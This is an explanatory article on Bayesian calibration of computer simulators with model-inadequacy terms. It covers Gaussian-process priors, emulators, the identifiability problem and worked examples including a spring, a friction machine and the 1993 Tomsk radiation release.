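# Bayesian calibration with model-inadequacy terms: predicting systems and quantities that have not been tested

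## What it means to predict something that has not been tested

Bayesian calibration with a model-inadequacy term is a statistical method for making predictions from a model known to be imperfect. It fits the model's unknown constants to observations and treats the gap between model and reality as another unknown with its own probability distribution. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed the method for large scientific computer codes and illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Siberia. They called the gap model inadequacy, though many later papers call it model discrepancy.

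People use such a method when they must make a decision that depends on a quantity they cannot measure first. The quantity may lie in the future, inside a living patient, or in an accident that nobody would stage. The lack of a measurement makes the prediction valuable, but it also means the prediction cannot be checked directly. An analyst can compare the model with existing measurements, and must then argue from those to the unmeasured quantity. How much the prediction relies on that argument depends on which measurements are missing.

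### Four kinds of untested prediction

The easiest prediction is for a new input inside the tested range. For example, a laboratory has measured how much a metal bar expands at 100, 200 and 300 degrees and wants the figure for 250. The measurements on both sides closely constrain the answer, and even a poor model does little harm because the neighbouring data can be used to correct it.

Predicting at a new input outside the tested range, which statisticians call extrapolation, is harder than predicting inside it, which they call interpolation, because the data lie on only one side. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) fitted a model of how the layered mirrors in chip-making machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light withstand heat. They then predicted the response at temperatures far above those used in the fit.

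Sometimes we can observe the system but not the quantity we want to predict. A scanner can measure how far a patient's aorta widens at each heartbeat, but a surgeon worried about rupture wants to know the stress at a point inside the wall. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, use wall stress as an example of a quantity of interest, the quantity an analysis is meant to predict. The model's past errors about width are in millimetres, and arithmetic alone can't convert them into errors about stress because only the model's own equations connect the two quantities.

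The system itself may also not exist yet. An AI developer who wants to predict what next year's model will be able to do has scores from earlier models and a rough idea of the planned training run, but no observations of that model. Designers of a new aircraft engine are in a similar position, except that they can rely on the gas laws, which will still hold when the engine runs. An unbuilt system often raises the other difficulties too. Next year's AI model will probably use more computing power than any model in the data, and its users may care about abilities that nobody measured on earlier models.

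### Simulators, calibration and Bayes' rule

The model, called a simulator in the literature, is a function η(x, θ) that takes inputs and returns an output. O'Hagan says in his lecture *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016) that a single evaluation can take anywhere from minutes to months. A trend curve drawn through ten points is also a simulator. The input x contains the conditions that can be set or measured in the real system, such as load, temperature or date. The calibration parameters θ are constants that can't be set or read off directly, so the analyst has to learn them from observations of the real system.

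Calibration here means fitting a simulator's constants to data. Confusingly, meteorologists also use the word for a separate property of stated probabilities. They call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A simulator whose constants have been fitted carefully can still produce 90% intervals that contain the true value only half the time. The share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals is less ambiguously called coverage.

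Bayesian calibration starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the distribution of belief once the data are in:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. Probability here means a degree of belief, as it does in Ranftl and colleagues' account. It cannot mean a long-run frequency, because a particular spring has one stiffness, which does not vary from trial to trial.

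The simulator for such a spring is η(x, θ) = θx, meaning that the spring stretches θ millimetres for every kilogram hung on it. An engineer thinks that θ is 1.8, 2.0 or 2.2, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. She hangs 10 kg on the spring and measures a stretch of 21 mm, using a ruler whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The three candidates predict 18, 20 and 22 mm, so they miss by 3, 1 and 1 mm. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−miss²/2), which gives 0.011, 0.607 and 0.607. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0.6%, 66.3% and 33.1%. The reading nearly rules out 1.8, but it fits 2.0 and 2.2 equally well, so the odds between them stay at two to one.

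To predict the stretch under 15 kg, she runs the simulator for each candidate, gets 27, 30 and 33 mm, and weights the results by the posterior. Her prediction is the average, about 31 mm, together with the spread around it. Modellers commonly used a cruder method in the past. UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reproduces a passage in which Kennedy and O'Hagan complain that modellers search for the best-fitting value and then use it as if it were known. Here, that would give a prediction of 30 mm and ignore the uncertainty about θ.

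### Gaussian processes

The parameters are a handful of numbers. A model's error is a whole function, since the simulator may be nearly right at 5 kg and far off at 20 kg, and Bayes' rule needs a prior for that function too. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. To specify one, the analyst chooses a mean, often zero, and a rule for how strongly the values at two inputs go together. Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, use a popular rule, the squared exponential. For a single input it reads

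Cov[f(x), f(x′)] = σ² exp(−((x − x′)/ℓ)²)

Here σ sets how far the function typically strays from its mean, and ℓ, the correlation length, sets how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls as the inputs move apart. The correlation is 0.78 at half a correlation length, 0.37 at one length and 0.02 at two. If the mean is zero and a measurement fixes the function at 3 for some input, the prediction half a correlation length away is 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.63σ. Two lengths away it is 0.05, with a standard deviation of almost σ, which is nearly the same as the prediction with no measurement. Predictions drift back toward the prior very little between closely spaced data points, but far beyond the last data point they depend only on the prior.

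Volodina and Challenor show the behaviour on a toy function, exp(x/2) + 4 cos x, which they evaluate at six points between −4 and 3. Their fitted process passes through all six points with no uncertainty, and its band widens between them. The true curve stays inside the band of two standard deviations except for small misses near the ends of the range, where extrapolation begins.

### Six sources of uncertainty

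Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish six reasons why a prediction may miss. A climate model can illustrate all of them.

- Parameter uncertainty: nobody knows the right value of θ. How strongly the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide is a constant of this sort.
- Model inadequacy: the simulator would miss even with the right θ. Volodina and Challenor give the example of clouds. Global models typically divide the world into cells 100 to 300 km wide, which is too coarse to compute clouds explicitly, so the code replaces them with an approximation.
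- Residual variability: the real process does not repeat itself under the same conditions. Two Januaries with the same sunlight and the same gases bring different weather.
- Parametric variability: some inputs vary in ways that the user cannot fix in advance or chooses to leave open, so the prediction has to cover their whole range. Nobody can specify the volcanic eruptions of the next decade.
- Observation error: thermometers and satellites are slightly off.
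- Code uncertainty: a run takes so long that the output at most settings stays unknown. Modellers fill the gaps with an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for the simulator, which is often itself a Gaussian process.

Not every item applies to every problem. In *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022), the calibration data came from another simulation rather than a laboratory, so there is no observation error. Residual variability, inadequacy and code uncertainty remain, and for simplicity the analysis gives each an error term of the same constant variance. This suits inadequacy badly, because a model that is too high at one input is usually too high at nearby inputs as well. *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a documentation page for the emulation package mogp-emulator, warns that ignoring this correlation makes predictions less accurate.

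The six uncertainties also differ in how much further work can reduce them. Parameter uncertainty tends to shrink as observations arrive, and code uncertainty as runs accumulate, but no amount of data removes natural variation such as that in the weather. Model inadequacy is harder to deal with, because observations reveal it only under the conditions in which they were made.

### Physical and tuning parameters

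Inadequacy is the difference between the real process, averaged over its random variation, and the simulator's output at the true parameter values. But if the simulator is wrong, the true values are not the ones that make it fit perfectly, so it is unclear what makes them true. Kennedy and O'Hagan raised this problem with the definition themselves, in a passage that UQ4COVID also reproduces.

A physical parameter, such as the density of steel, has a true value that does not depend on the simulator. Li and Xiong count climate sensitivity and the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat among the physical parameters. A tuning parameter exists only inside the model. For example, a multiplier that represents clouds too small for the grid corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere, and its best value is whatever makes the output fit the observations.

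A parameter can have a physical name without having an obvious physical value. O'Hagan imagines an object placed in a hot medium, which warms up and then cools as the medium cools. His simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), while the reality he invents for it follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^−1.5. The parameter θ₁ is the initial heating rate, which is 10 in the invented reality. The parameter θ₂ controls the cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so O'Hagan had to choose a definition for its true value. He based it on the slope of the logarithm of the curve at its point of inflection and got 0.413, though someone else could reasonably have chosen a different definition.

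The main reason to trust a simulator outside the data is that its constants have a meaning that carries over to the new conditions. A constant that has been adjusted to compensate for the simulator's errors in one range no longer has that meaning. This matters little for interpolation, where any θ that fits the data will do.

### Why more data can make a wrong answer firmer

Ordinary fitting assumes that each observation equals η(x, θ) plus independent noise, which means that some value of θ makes the simulator exact and any remaining discrepancy is measurement error. On this assumption, the errors average out, so a hundred readings give a much narrower posterior than one. But the simulator's own error does not average out, and the fit compensates for it by distorting the estimate of θ.

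Suppose that the engineer's spring stiffens under load. At light loads it stretches 2.2 mm per kilogram, which is the true θ, but at 10 kg it stretches only 20.5 mm on average. Ten readings with that average leave her with odds of about 44,000 to 1 in favour of 2.0 over 2.2. If she instead allows any value of θ, with a vague prior, then after n readings with the same average her posterior centres on 2.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. The true value is 1.5 standard deviations from that centre after one reading, so her posterior still allows for it, but 15 standard deviations away after a hundred. The extra readings leave her estimate at 2.05 and narrow her uncertainty until it practically excludes 2.2.

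Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, call the value that such a fit settles on "pseudo-true". The posterior measures confidence about the pseudo-true value, not how far that value is from the physical one. The pseudo-true value also depends on the data. O'Hagan fitted his hot-object simulator to 91 observations from each of three time ranges. The true initial heating rate was 10, but the estimates were 10.57, 11.11 and 12.77 as the ranges moved later, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.19. The earliest range stops before the temperature peaks, and the fit to those data put the peak at 19.4, give or take 1.6, when the real peak is 12.2. The fit goes wrong in the same way in his even simpler example, a machine that loses some effort to friction.

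A test on fresh data may not reveal that a model will fail in its intended use. Lei and colleagues took one published model of the electrical activity of a human heart cell as the truth, generated noisy recordings from it, and fitted a closely related model to them. The fitted model included all the cell's currents, and only five behaved differently from those in the true model. The fit at one beat per second was excellent, and so was the prediction at two beats per second, which the fit had not used. But when they simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current, the use for which they wanted the model, the predictions were badly wrong. The uncertainty bands did not reveal the error, because the curves from 200 posterior draws were too close together to tell apart by eye. When Lei and colleagues fitted the true model to the same kind of recording, they recovered its parameters,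 so the data did not cause the failure. They recommend validating on data far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the intended use, but such data may not exist for a system that nobody has built.

Leaving out model inadequacy makes every conclusion conditional on a perfect simulator. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show with a simple example that the resulting estimates and predictions can be both biased and overconfident. According to mogp-emulator, an analyst who allows for no model error may also reject a useful model because it misses the data by more than measurement noise can explain. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding the missing term to the equation as an unknown function δ(x) with a Gaussian process prior.

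## The Kennedy-O'Hagan model, step by step

With the missing term added, the equation for a measurement z taken under conditions x is

z = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Kennedy and O'Hagan build their model on two assumptions. The first is that a measurement equals the real process, ζ(x), plus an error ε. The second is that the real process equals a multiple of the simulator's output at θ, plus the inadequacy δ(x), where θ stands for the true values of the calibration parameters. An analyst can run the simulator at any trial value, written t in the literature, but that choice does not affect the real process.

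The error ε is drawn independently for each measurement from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance λ. It includes the random variation of the process and the instrument's error. The factor ρ corrects the simulator's scale. Higgins, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*, describe a simulator that puts high and low values in roughly the right places but varies too much, which makes ρ less than 1, or too little, which makes ρ greater than 1. Several later versions of the method omit ρ, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

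The inadequacy δ(x) stays the same when somebody repeats a measurement, whereas ε changes every time. Including δ therefore corrects the false confidence of the engineer whose spring stiffened under load. Her readings at 10 kg averaged 20.5 mm, although the true θ of 2.2 predicts 22 mm. If she gives δ at that load a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, averaging a hundred readings cuts the variance due to the ruler from 1 to 0.01, but δ still contributes 2.25. Her posterior for θ still centres on 2.05, but its standard deviation is now 0.15 instead of 0.01, so the true value is one standard deviation away instead of fifteen.

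The correction depends on how large an error she allows for. With a standard deviation of 0.3 mm for δ, the true value would still be nearly five standard deviations away. She also can't determine from the readings how much of the gap comes from θ and how much from δ, which statisticians call the identifiability problem.

### Setting the priors

The analyst first writes down a prior for every unknown. For θ she can use physical knowledge. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2006), in *Computer Model Validation with Functional Output*, calibrated a vehicle suspension model that had two unknown damping constants. They asked engineers and modellers for a plausible range for each constant and treated every value in that range as equally likely.

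For δ, Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process with an unknown constant mean and the squared exponential rule, with a separate correlation length for each input. Separate lengths are useful when, for example, a model of drifting smoke has errors that persist for kilometres downwind but change quickly across the wind. The constants that define the process, such as its standard deviation σ and its correlation lengths, are hyperparameters and need their own priors or estimates. Other priors for δ are possible, and the choice can greatly affect predictions outside the range of the data.

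The noise variance λ may not need a prior if the laboratory already knows how accurate its instrument is. Otherwise, the analyst estimates λ along with the other unknowns.

### Replacing a slow simulator

Computing the posterior requires the simulator's output at thousands of values of θ. In *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction*, Higdon, Kennedy and colleagues drew 5,000 samples for a small demonstration with one calibration parameter. The suspension code takes an hour per run, so 5,000 consecutive runs would take about seven months.

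An emulator avoids this. The analyst runs the simulator at a limited number of settings of x and t, spread across their plausible ranges. The analyst then treats η as an unknown function with a Gaussian process prior and treats the runs as observations of it. For any new setting, the emulator predicts the output and gives a standard deviation. Bayarri and colleagues built theirs from 65 runs over nine inputs.

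The number of runs an emulator needs depends on the number of inputs. In Higdon and colleagues' demonstration, which had one input x and one parameter t, 20 runs gave almost the same answer as unlimited runs. In another problem, with ten calibration parameters and 400 runs, uncertainty about the simulator's output had a large effect on the results.

Other fast approximations, such as neural networks and random forests, could also serve as the emulator. But Schenk and Romero (2026) point out in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* that it is hard to carry the uncertainty in these models' predictions into the rest of the calculation. A Gaussian process, by contrast, provides a variance that fits directly into the likelihood. If the simulator is fast, the analyst can skip the emulator and call the code itself.

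### Forming the likelihood and computing the posterior

The data now consist of field measurements z, taken on the real system, and code runs y. For given values of θ and the hyperparameters, all these numbers together follow one joint normal distribution, because the two Gaussian processes and the noise are all normal. The likelihood is the density of that distribution at the observed numbers. To calculate it, the analyst needs their means and the covariance of each pair. If c₁ is the covariance rule for the simulator and c₂ the rule for the inadequacy, the covariances are:

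- Two field measurements: ρ²c₁ + c₂, plus λ when a measurement is paired with itself.
- A field measurement and a code run: ρc₁.
- Two code runs: c₁.

The inadequacy rule c₂ appears only between field measurements, because the code outputs don't depend on δ. The parameter θ enters through c₁. Each code run has known inputs (x, t), while each field measurement has a known x and the unknown θ in place of t. A trial value of θ therefore gives each field measurement a position among the code runs in input space. If the nearby runs gave outputs similar to the measurements, the likelihood is high. If they gave very different outputs, then either the true θ differs from the trial value or δ is large, and the priors determine how much posterior probability each explanation gets.

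The posterior is usually too complicated to work out on paper, so Higdon and colleagues draw samples from it with the Metropolis algorithm, a simple form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts at some value of θ and proposes a random move. If the posterior density at the proposed value is at least as high, it accepts the move. If the density is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one, and otherwise stays at the current value. After many steps, the values visited form a sample from the posterior.

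The engineer's original fit to a single reading, without δ, shows why this works. It made 2.0 twice as probable as 2.2. The algorithm accepts a proposed move from 2.0 to 2.2 half the time and a proposed move back every time, so in the long run it spends twice as long at 2.0. It uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so there is no need to calculate the denominator in Bayes' rule.

### Predicting at a new input

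For each sampled θ, the analyst multiplies the simulator's output at the tested inputs by ρ and subtracts the result from the measurements, which leaves δ plus noise. She conditions the Gaussian process for δ on these remainders to get its mean and standard deviation at the new input, then adds the mean to ρη(x, θ) to get the prediction for this θ. Repeating this over the whole sample, and including the emulator's uncertainty if she uses an emulator, gives the full predictive distribution.

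An example with a single observation shows how the inferred inadequacy behaves. Suppose ρ = 1, θ is known, and δ has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The correlation between δ at two inputs is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in length scales. This is the squared exponential rule with d² divided by 2, so a length scale here is about 0.7 of the correlation length defined earlier. At one tested input, the real value is exactly 0.8 above the simulator's output, so δ = 0.8 there.

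Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give the general formulas for the mean and variance of a Gaussian process after any number of observations. With one exact observation and these priors, they reduce to

mean = r × 0.8  and  variance = 1 − r²

where r is the correlation between the tested input and the new one. One length scale away, r = exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The mean is 0.607 × 0.8 = 0.49, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.368) = 0.80. Three length scales away, r = exp(−9/2) = 0.011, which gives a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.00.

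| Distance in length scales | Correlation | Mean of δ | Standard deviation of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

If the simulator's output is 10 at both new inputs, the prediction is 10.49 ± 0.80 one length scale away and 10.01 ± 1.00 three length scales away. The nearer prediction is corrected by more than half of the known error, but its uncertainty is only a fifth smaller than the prior's. The farther prediction is essentially the simulator's output with the prior's uncertainty.

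Measurement noise weakens the correction further. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean one length scale away would fall from 0.49 to 0.39 and the standard deviation there would rise to 0.84.

The uncertainty far from the data is therefore an assumption. The band stops widening at a standard deviation of 1 because the analyst chose that value or estimated it from the tested range. If the simulator's error grows to 4 at three length scales from the data, the truth lies four standard deviations from the prediction, and the measurements in the tested range may show no sign of it. Because of this risk, *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2018) proposes a variant for nuclear reactor codes that avoids extrapolating the learned inadequacy.

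### Fitting everything at once or in sequence

Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated the emulator's hyperparameters from the code runs alone, then held those fixed and used the field measurements to estimate ρ, λ and the hyperparameters of δ. They then computed the posterior for θ as if all these estimates were exact. Wu and colleagues call this kind of procedure the modular Bayesian approach. A fully Bayesian analysis instead treats θ, ρ, λ and all the hyperparameters as unknowns and samples them together.

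Fixing the hyperparameters at estimated values is faster than a full Bayesian analysis, which has to invert a covariance matrix each time it evaluates new values. The matrix has one row for each data point, and the work grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. In the suspension problem, Bayarri and colleagues broke the output, a curve of load against time, into 289 wavelet coefficients, each measuring how strongly a short wave pattern is present at a particular time and scale. Each coefficient needed an emulator with 20 hyperparameters, or 5,780 in all. They judged a full Bayesian treatment infeasible and used maximum likelihood, which picks the hyperparameter values that make the code runs most probable.

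Fitting in sequence also prevents the field measurements from distorting the emulator. In a joint fit, those measurements help to set the emulator's hyperparameters, so a disagreement between the simulator and reality can make the emulator approximate the simulator less accurately. Fitting the emulator only to code runs avoids this, and the analyst can then check the emulator separately by leaving out runs and predicting them.

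Fixing the hyperparameters at single values leaves their uncertainty out of the final bands. Suppose the field data leave the standard deviation of δ equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. An analyst who settles on 1 will report a standard deviation of 1 far from the data. Averaging the variances over both possibilities gives a standard deviation of √((0.25 + 4)/2), or about 1.46, so her band is about a third too narrow. The problem is worst for δ, because usually only a handful of field measurements inform its hyperparameters, while dozens or hundreds of runs may inform the emulator's.

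Bayarri and colleagues regard the full justification of such fixed estimates as an open theoretical question. They cite simulations by Nagy in which predictions from fixed estimates were about as accurate as Bayesian ones, in problems with up to ten inputs and seven runs per input. Their own 65 runs for nine inputs just meet that ratio. But those simulations concern the emulator, so they provide little evidence about δ. Collins and colleagues add that full Bayesian inference can improve the coverage of prediction intervals, especially when there are few runs or many inputs. A reasonable compromise is to fix the emulator's hyperparameters and sample those of δ, because most of the uncertainty is about δ.

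### From single numbers to curves, and into software

Higdon and colleagues sampled the hyperparameters and θ together by MCMC, so their predictions account for uncertainty in both. They applied the method to a particle accelerator and to spot welding. In the welding problem, the simulator disagreed with the field data at every value of θ, so a fit without δ could not have worked. They also argue that a crude simulator may be better if it runs fast enough to explore the posterior thoroughly, and they used one for the accelerator. A crude simulator has a larger inadequacy, so using one helps only if the field data are sufficient to estimate that inadequacy well.

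Bayarri and colleagues extended the method to jagged output curves and to parts that differ slightly from their specifications. Their field data came from one vehicle driven over a test course seven times. Besides the two damping constants, the unknowns included the deviations of seven properties of components, such as the tyres and bushings, from their nominal values. Each wavelet coefficient had its own inadequacy term, with a prior that pulled it towards zero. They chose this prior partly because modellers tend to assume that their codes have no bias, and would be more likely to believe in a bias that appeared despite the prior.

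Because they had tested only one vehicle specification, they let the inadequacy vary over time but not with the design. Seven drives show well how the code errs for that vehicle, but give no information about whether the error would be the same for a heavier one. Engineers, however, build such models mainly to predict altered designs.

Twenty years later, existing software can do most of this. Schenk and Romero's Python package ACBICI sorts calibration problems by whether they need an inadequacy term and whether they need an emulator. In each case, the user can supply the noise variance or have the package estimate it.

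| Type | Inadequacy term | Emulator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | The engineer's original spring calculation |
| B | No | Yes | Higdon and colleagues' demonstration with 20 runs |
| C | Yes | No | Kennedy and O'Hagan's analysis of the Tomsk release, described below |
| D | Yes | Yes | Bayarri and colleagues' suspension model |

Schenk and Romero also list older R packages, including CaliCo and Calibrator, and the Python package KOH-GPJax. They find that most practical applications still calibrate one output at a time, although engineering systems often have several related outputs. ACBICI can fit several together. Collins and colleagues describe a common shortcut for outputs such as maps and time series, which represents each output by a few coefficients and emulates each coefficient separately, much as Bayarri and colleagues did with wavelets.

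According to Collins and colleagues, most Gaussian process packages concentrate on finding a single best set of hyperparameters. Anyone who wants the full posterior often has to write the model in a general-purpose system such as Stan or PyMC. The easier method therefore tends to give narrower bands, and its convenience does not settle the choice between full and modular estimation.

### The Tomsk release

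On 6 April 1993, an explosion in a facility that handled uranium solution at the Tomsk-7 plant briefly released radioactive material. That September, a helicopter survey measured how much ruthenium-106 had settled on the ground. Higgins and colleagues studied the data for Britain's food safety authorities, who would have to decide quickly, from few measurements, where to ban food sales after such an accident.

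The simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a simple formula for how a cloud of material spreads and settles as the wind carries it. Its inputs x were the distance downwind of the plant and the distance from the plume's centre line. Kennedy and O'Hagan calibrated the logarithms of two parameters, the amount of material released and the speed at which it settled. They gave each logarithm a normal prior with a variance of 5, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about nine in either direction. The formula takes almost no time to compute, so they needed no emulator.

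Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted the plume model with an inadequacy term to 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the 695 survey measurements and predicted the logarithm of the deposition at 670 other survey points. For comparison, they also fitted the plume model alone by least squares and interpolated the measurements with a Gaussian process alone. The plume model with the inadequacy term had a root-mean-square error of 0.37 with 20 measurements and 0.36 with 25. The plume model alone had errors of 0.76 with 20 and 0.66 with 25. Interpolation alone had an error of 0.75 with 10 measurements and 0.76 with 15.

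On this scale, an error of 0.36 means a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.4, and 0.66 means a factor of about 1.9. The simulator and the measurements together did much better than either did alone. The plume model supplied the overall shape that a couple of dozen points could not reveal, and the inadequacy term corrected it where measurements showed local errors. The stated uncertainties were less satisfactory. Kennedy and O'Hagan found more extreme errors than expected under a normal distribution, some of them several stated standard deviations, although interpolation alone was worse in this respect.

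Tomsk was also a favourable case. Higgins and colleagues observe that a simple plume describes the Tomsk data well, but that such a model can fail when the wind changes, it rains or the ground is hilly. If the simulator is poor, ρ shrinks its contribution and the prediction comes mainly from δ, which interpolates between measurements. This is a sensible fallback inside the surveyed area, but it needs measurements nearby. The food bans would have extended beyond the area the helicopter covered, and all 670 test points came from inside it.

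The test also scored only the predicted deposition, not the values inferred for the amount released and the settling speed. The sum of the simulator output and the inadequacy term can be accurate even when both are wrong.

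## Why data cannot separate the parameters from the model's error

The identifiability problem in the engineer's spring example affects every simulator, because the simulator's output and its inadequacy enter the measurements only as a sum. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), the problem came up in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper.

### Every parameter value has a matching error

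Leave out the scale factor ρ and the measurement noise, so that reality is ζ(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x). Now pick any value of θ, however implausible, and define

δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ)

With this δ, the chosen θ reproduces reality exactly at every x, and so does any other θ with its own δ. Unlimited measurements would determine the whole curve ζ(x) within the tested range, but every θ would still fit it exactly. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, point out that the pair of θ and δ remains undetermined even if both reality and the simulator are known completely. The parameter θ in this model is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it uniquely.

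The analyst still gets a posterior for θ, and it usually differs from her prior. Once she knows reality at the tested inputs, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | ζ) ∝ p(θ) × p(δ = ζ − η(·, θ))

The last factor is the prior probability density of the error that this θ would require. The data determine which error goes with each θ, and the analyst's priors on θ and on the error then rank the pairs. She therefore favours values of θ that require the kind of error she expected before seeing the data.

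The engineer's answer depended on how large a model error she allowed for, and unlimited readings at 10 kg would not change that. Suppose those readings showed that the average stretch was exactly 20.5 mm. The model error δ would then have to be +0.5 mm if θ is 2.0, and −1.5 mm if θ is 2.2. With her two-to-one prior in favour of 2.0, the posterior odds for 2.0 are about 3 to 1 if the standard deviation for δ is 1.5 mm, and about 130,000 to 1 if it is 0.3 mm.

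Simulators with many parameters add a second ambiguity, because different settings can give almost identical outputs even without δ. O'Hagan notes that the choice among these settings then also depends on the priors.

### A machine with friction

O'Hagan's simplest example is a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator predicts work of βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort if it lost nothing. In the reality he invents, friction takes a growing share:

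ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true β is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero effort, where the losses vanish. At an effort of 4, the machine delivers 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would deliver without losses.

The following table gives the error that three values of β would need in order to match the real machine.

| Effort x | Real work | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.565 | δ if β = 0.50 |
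|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | 0.052 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | 0.001 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.093 | 0.167 |

In every row, βx plus δ equals the real work, whichever column we use. Someone who knows about friction will recognise the first column, where the error is always a loss that grows with effort. But that knowledge comes from physics, and the measurements of work would be the same without it.

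O'Hagan first fitted the machine without an inadequacy term, using noisy observations spread evenly over three ranges of effort. His estimates of β follow, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
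| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate based on 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, and 17 standard deviations from the estimate based on 91 between 2 and 6. The two estimates also differ by about three standard deviations, so an analyst who had both datasets might suspect the simulator. An analyst with only one would have little reason to, because, as O'Hagan remarks, even this machine needs a lot of data before any curvature shows. One estimate in the table, 0.656, is almost right, but only by luck. Tripling the data in that range moved it to 0.611, and unlimited data would move it to 0.605.

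The limits in the last row are weighted averages of the machine's measured efficiency, which is work divided by effort. Fitting a straight line through the origin weights each efficiency by the square of the effort, so large efforts dominate. For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the average matches the efficiency at an effort of about 3, which is 0.65/1.15 = 0.565. The fit therefore measures how well the machine works under a fairly heavy load, and it is a mistake to read that number as β.

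### What a zero-mean inadequacy term repairs

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a model-inadequacy term δ(x) with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior and fitted the model to observations of the machine with x between 0 and 4. The posterior for β became much wider. More data no longer made the estimate worse, but it did not make it more precise either, and the posterior still missed the true value of 0.65.

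A likely reason is visible in the table of matching errors. A zero-mean prior makes positive and negative errors equally likely, and small errors more likely than large ones. The matching error for the true β is negative everywhere and reaches −0.433 at an effort of 4, while the one for a β of 0.565 changes sign and never exceeds 0.1 in size between 0 and 4. The prior therefore favours the wrong slope, however many observations are collected.

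Ranftl and colleagues write that an inadequacy term helps to prevent biased parameter estimates, and they call careful prior specification essential. The machine example shows that how much the term helps depends on the prior. A generic prior removed the false confidence but could not recover the correct parameter value.

Prediction went better. At an effort of 1.5, inside the tested range, the predictions were accurate and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, extra data did not help because all of it came from efforts below 4. O'Hagan describes the prediction at 6 as acceptable and warns that predictions get worse at larger efforts.

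A prediction can be acceptable at an effort of 6 and fail further out, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Far from the data, δ returns to its prior, so the prediction becomes βx with a fixed allowance for error. Suppose the posterior for β has a mean of 0.565 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that δ has already returned to a prior standard deviation of 0.43 by an effort of 6. The prediction there is 3.4 ± 0.5, and the real value of 3.0 lies within one standard deviation. At an effort of 20, the prediction is 11.3 ± 1.1. The real value is 6.5, more than four standard deviations lower, because the error has grown twelvefold while the standard deviation has only doubled.

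### Adding what is known about friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan next restricted δ to functions that behave like friction. They imposed four conditions:

- δ(0) = 0, because no effort produces no work.
- δ′(0) = 0, because the machine reaches its theoretical efficiency at very low efforts.
- δ′(0.5) < 0, because the losses are growing at an effort of 0.5.
- δ′(1.5) < 0, because they are still growing at 1.5.

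Calibration with this prior recovered the true value of β. The slope of the real curve at effort x is β + δ′(x), so under the second condition, δ′(0) = 0, β equals the slope at zero effort, which measurements can determine. This condition builds the physical definition of β into the prior and so makes β identifiable.

The two conditions on growing losses also help when data near zero are scarce. The real curve has a slope of 0.619 at an effort of 0.5. If δ′(0.5) is negative, β must be larger than 0.619, which rules out the estimate of 0.565. The slope at 1.5 is 0.562, so the last condition rules out only smaller values of β.

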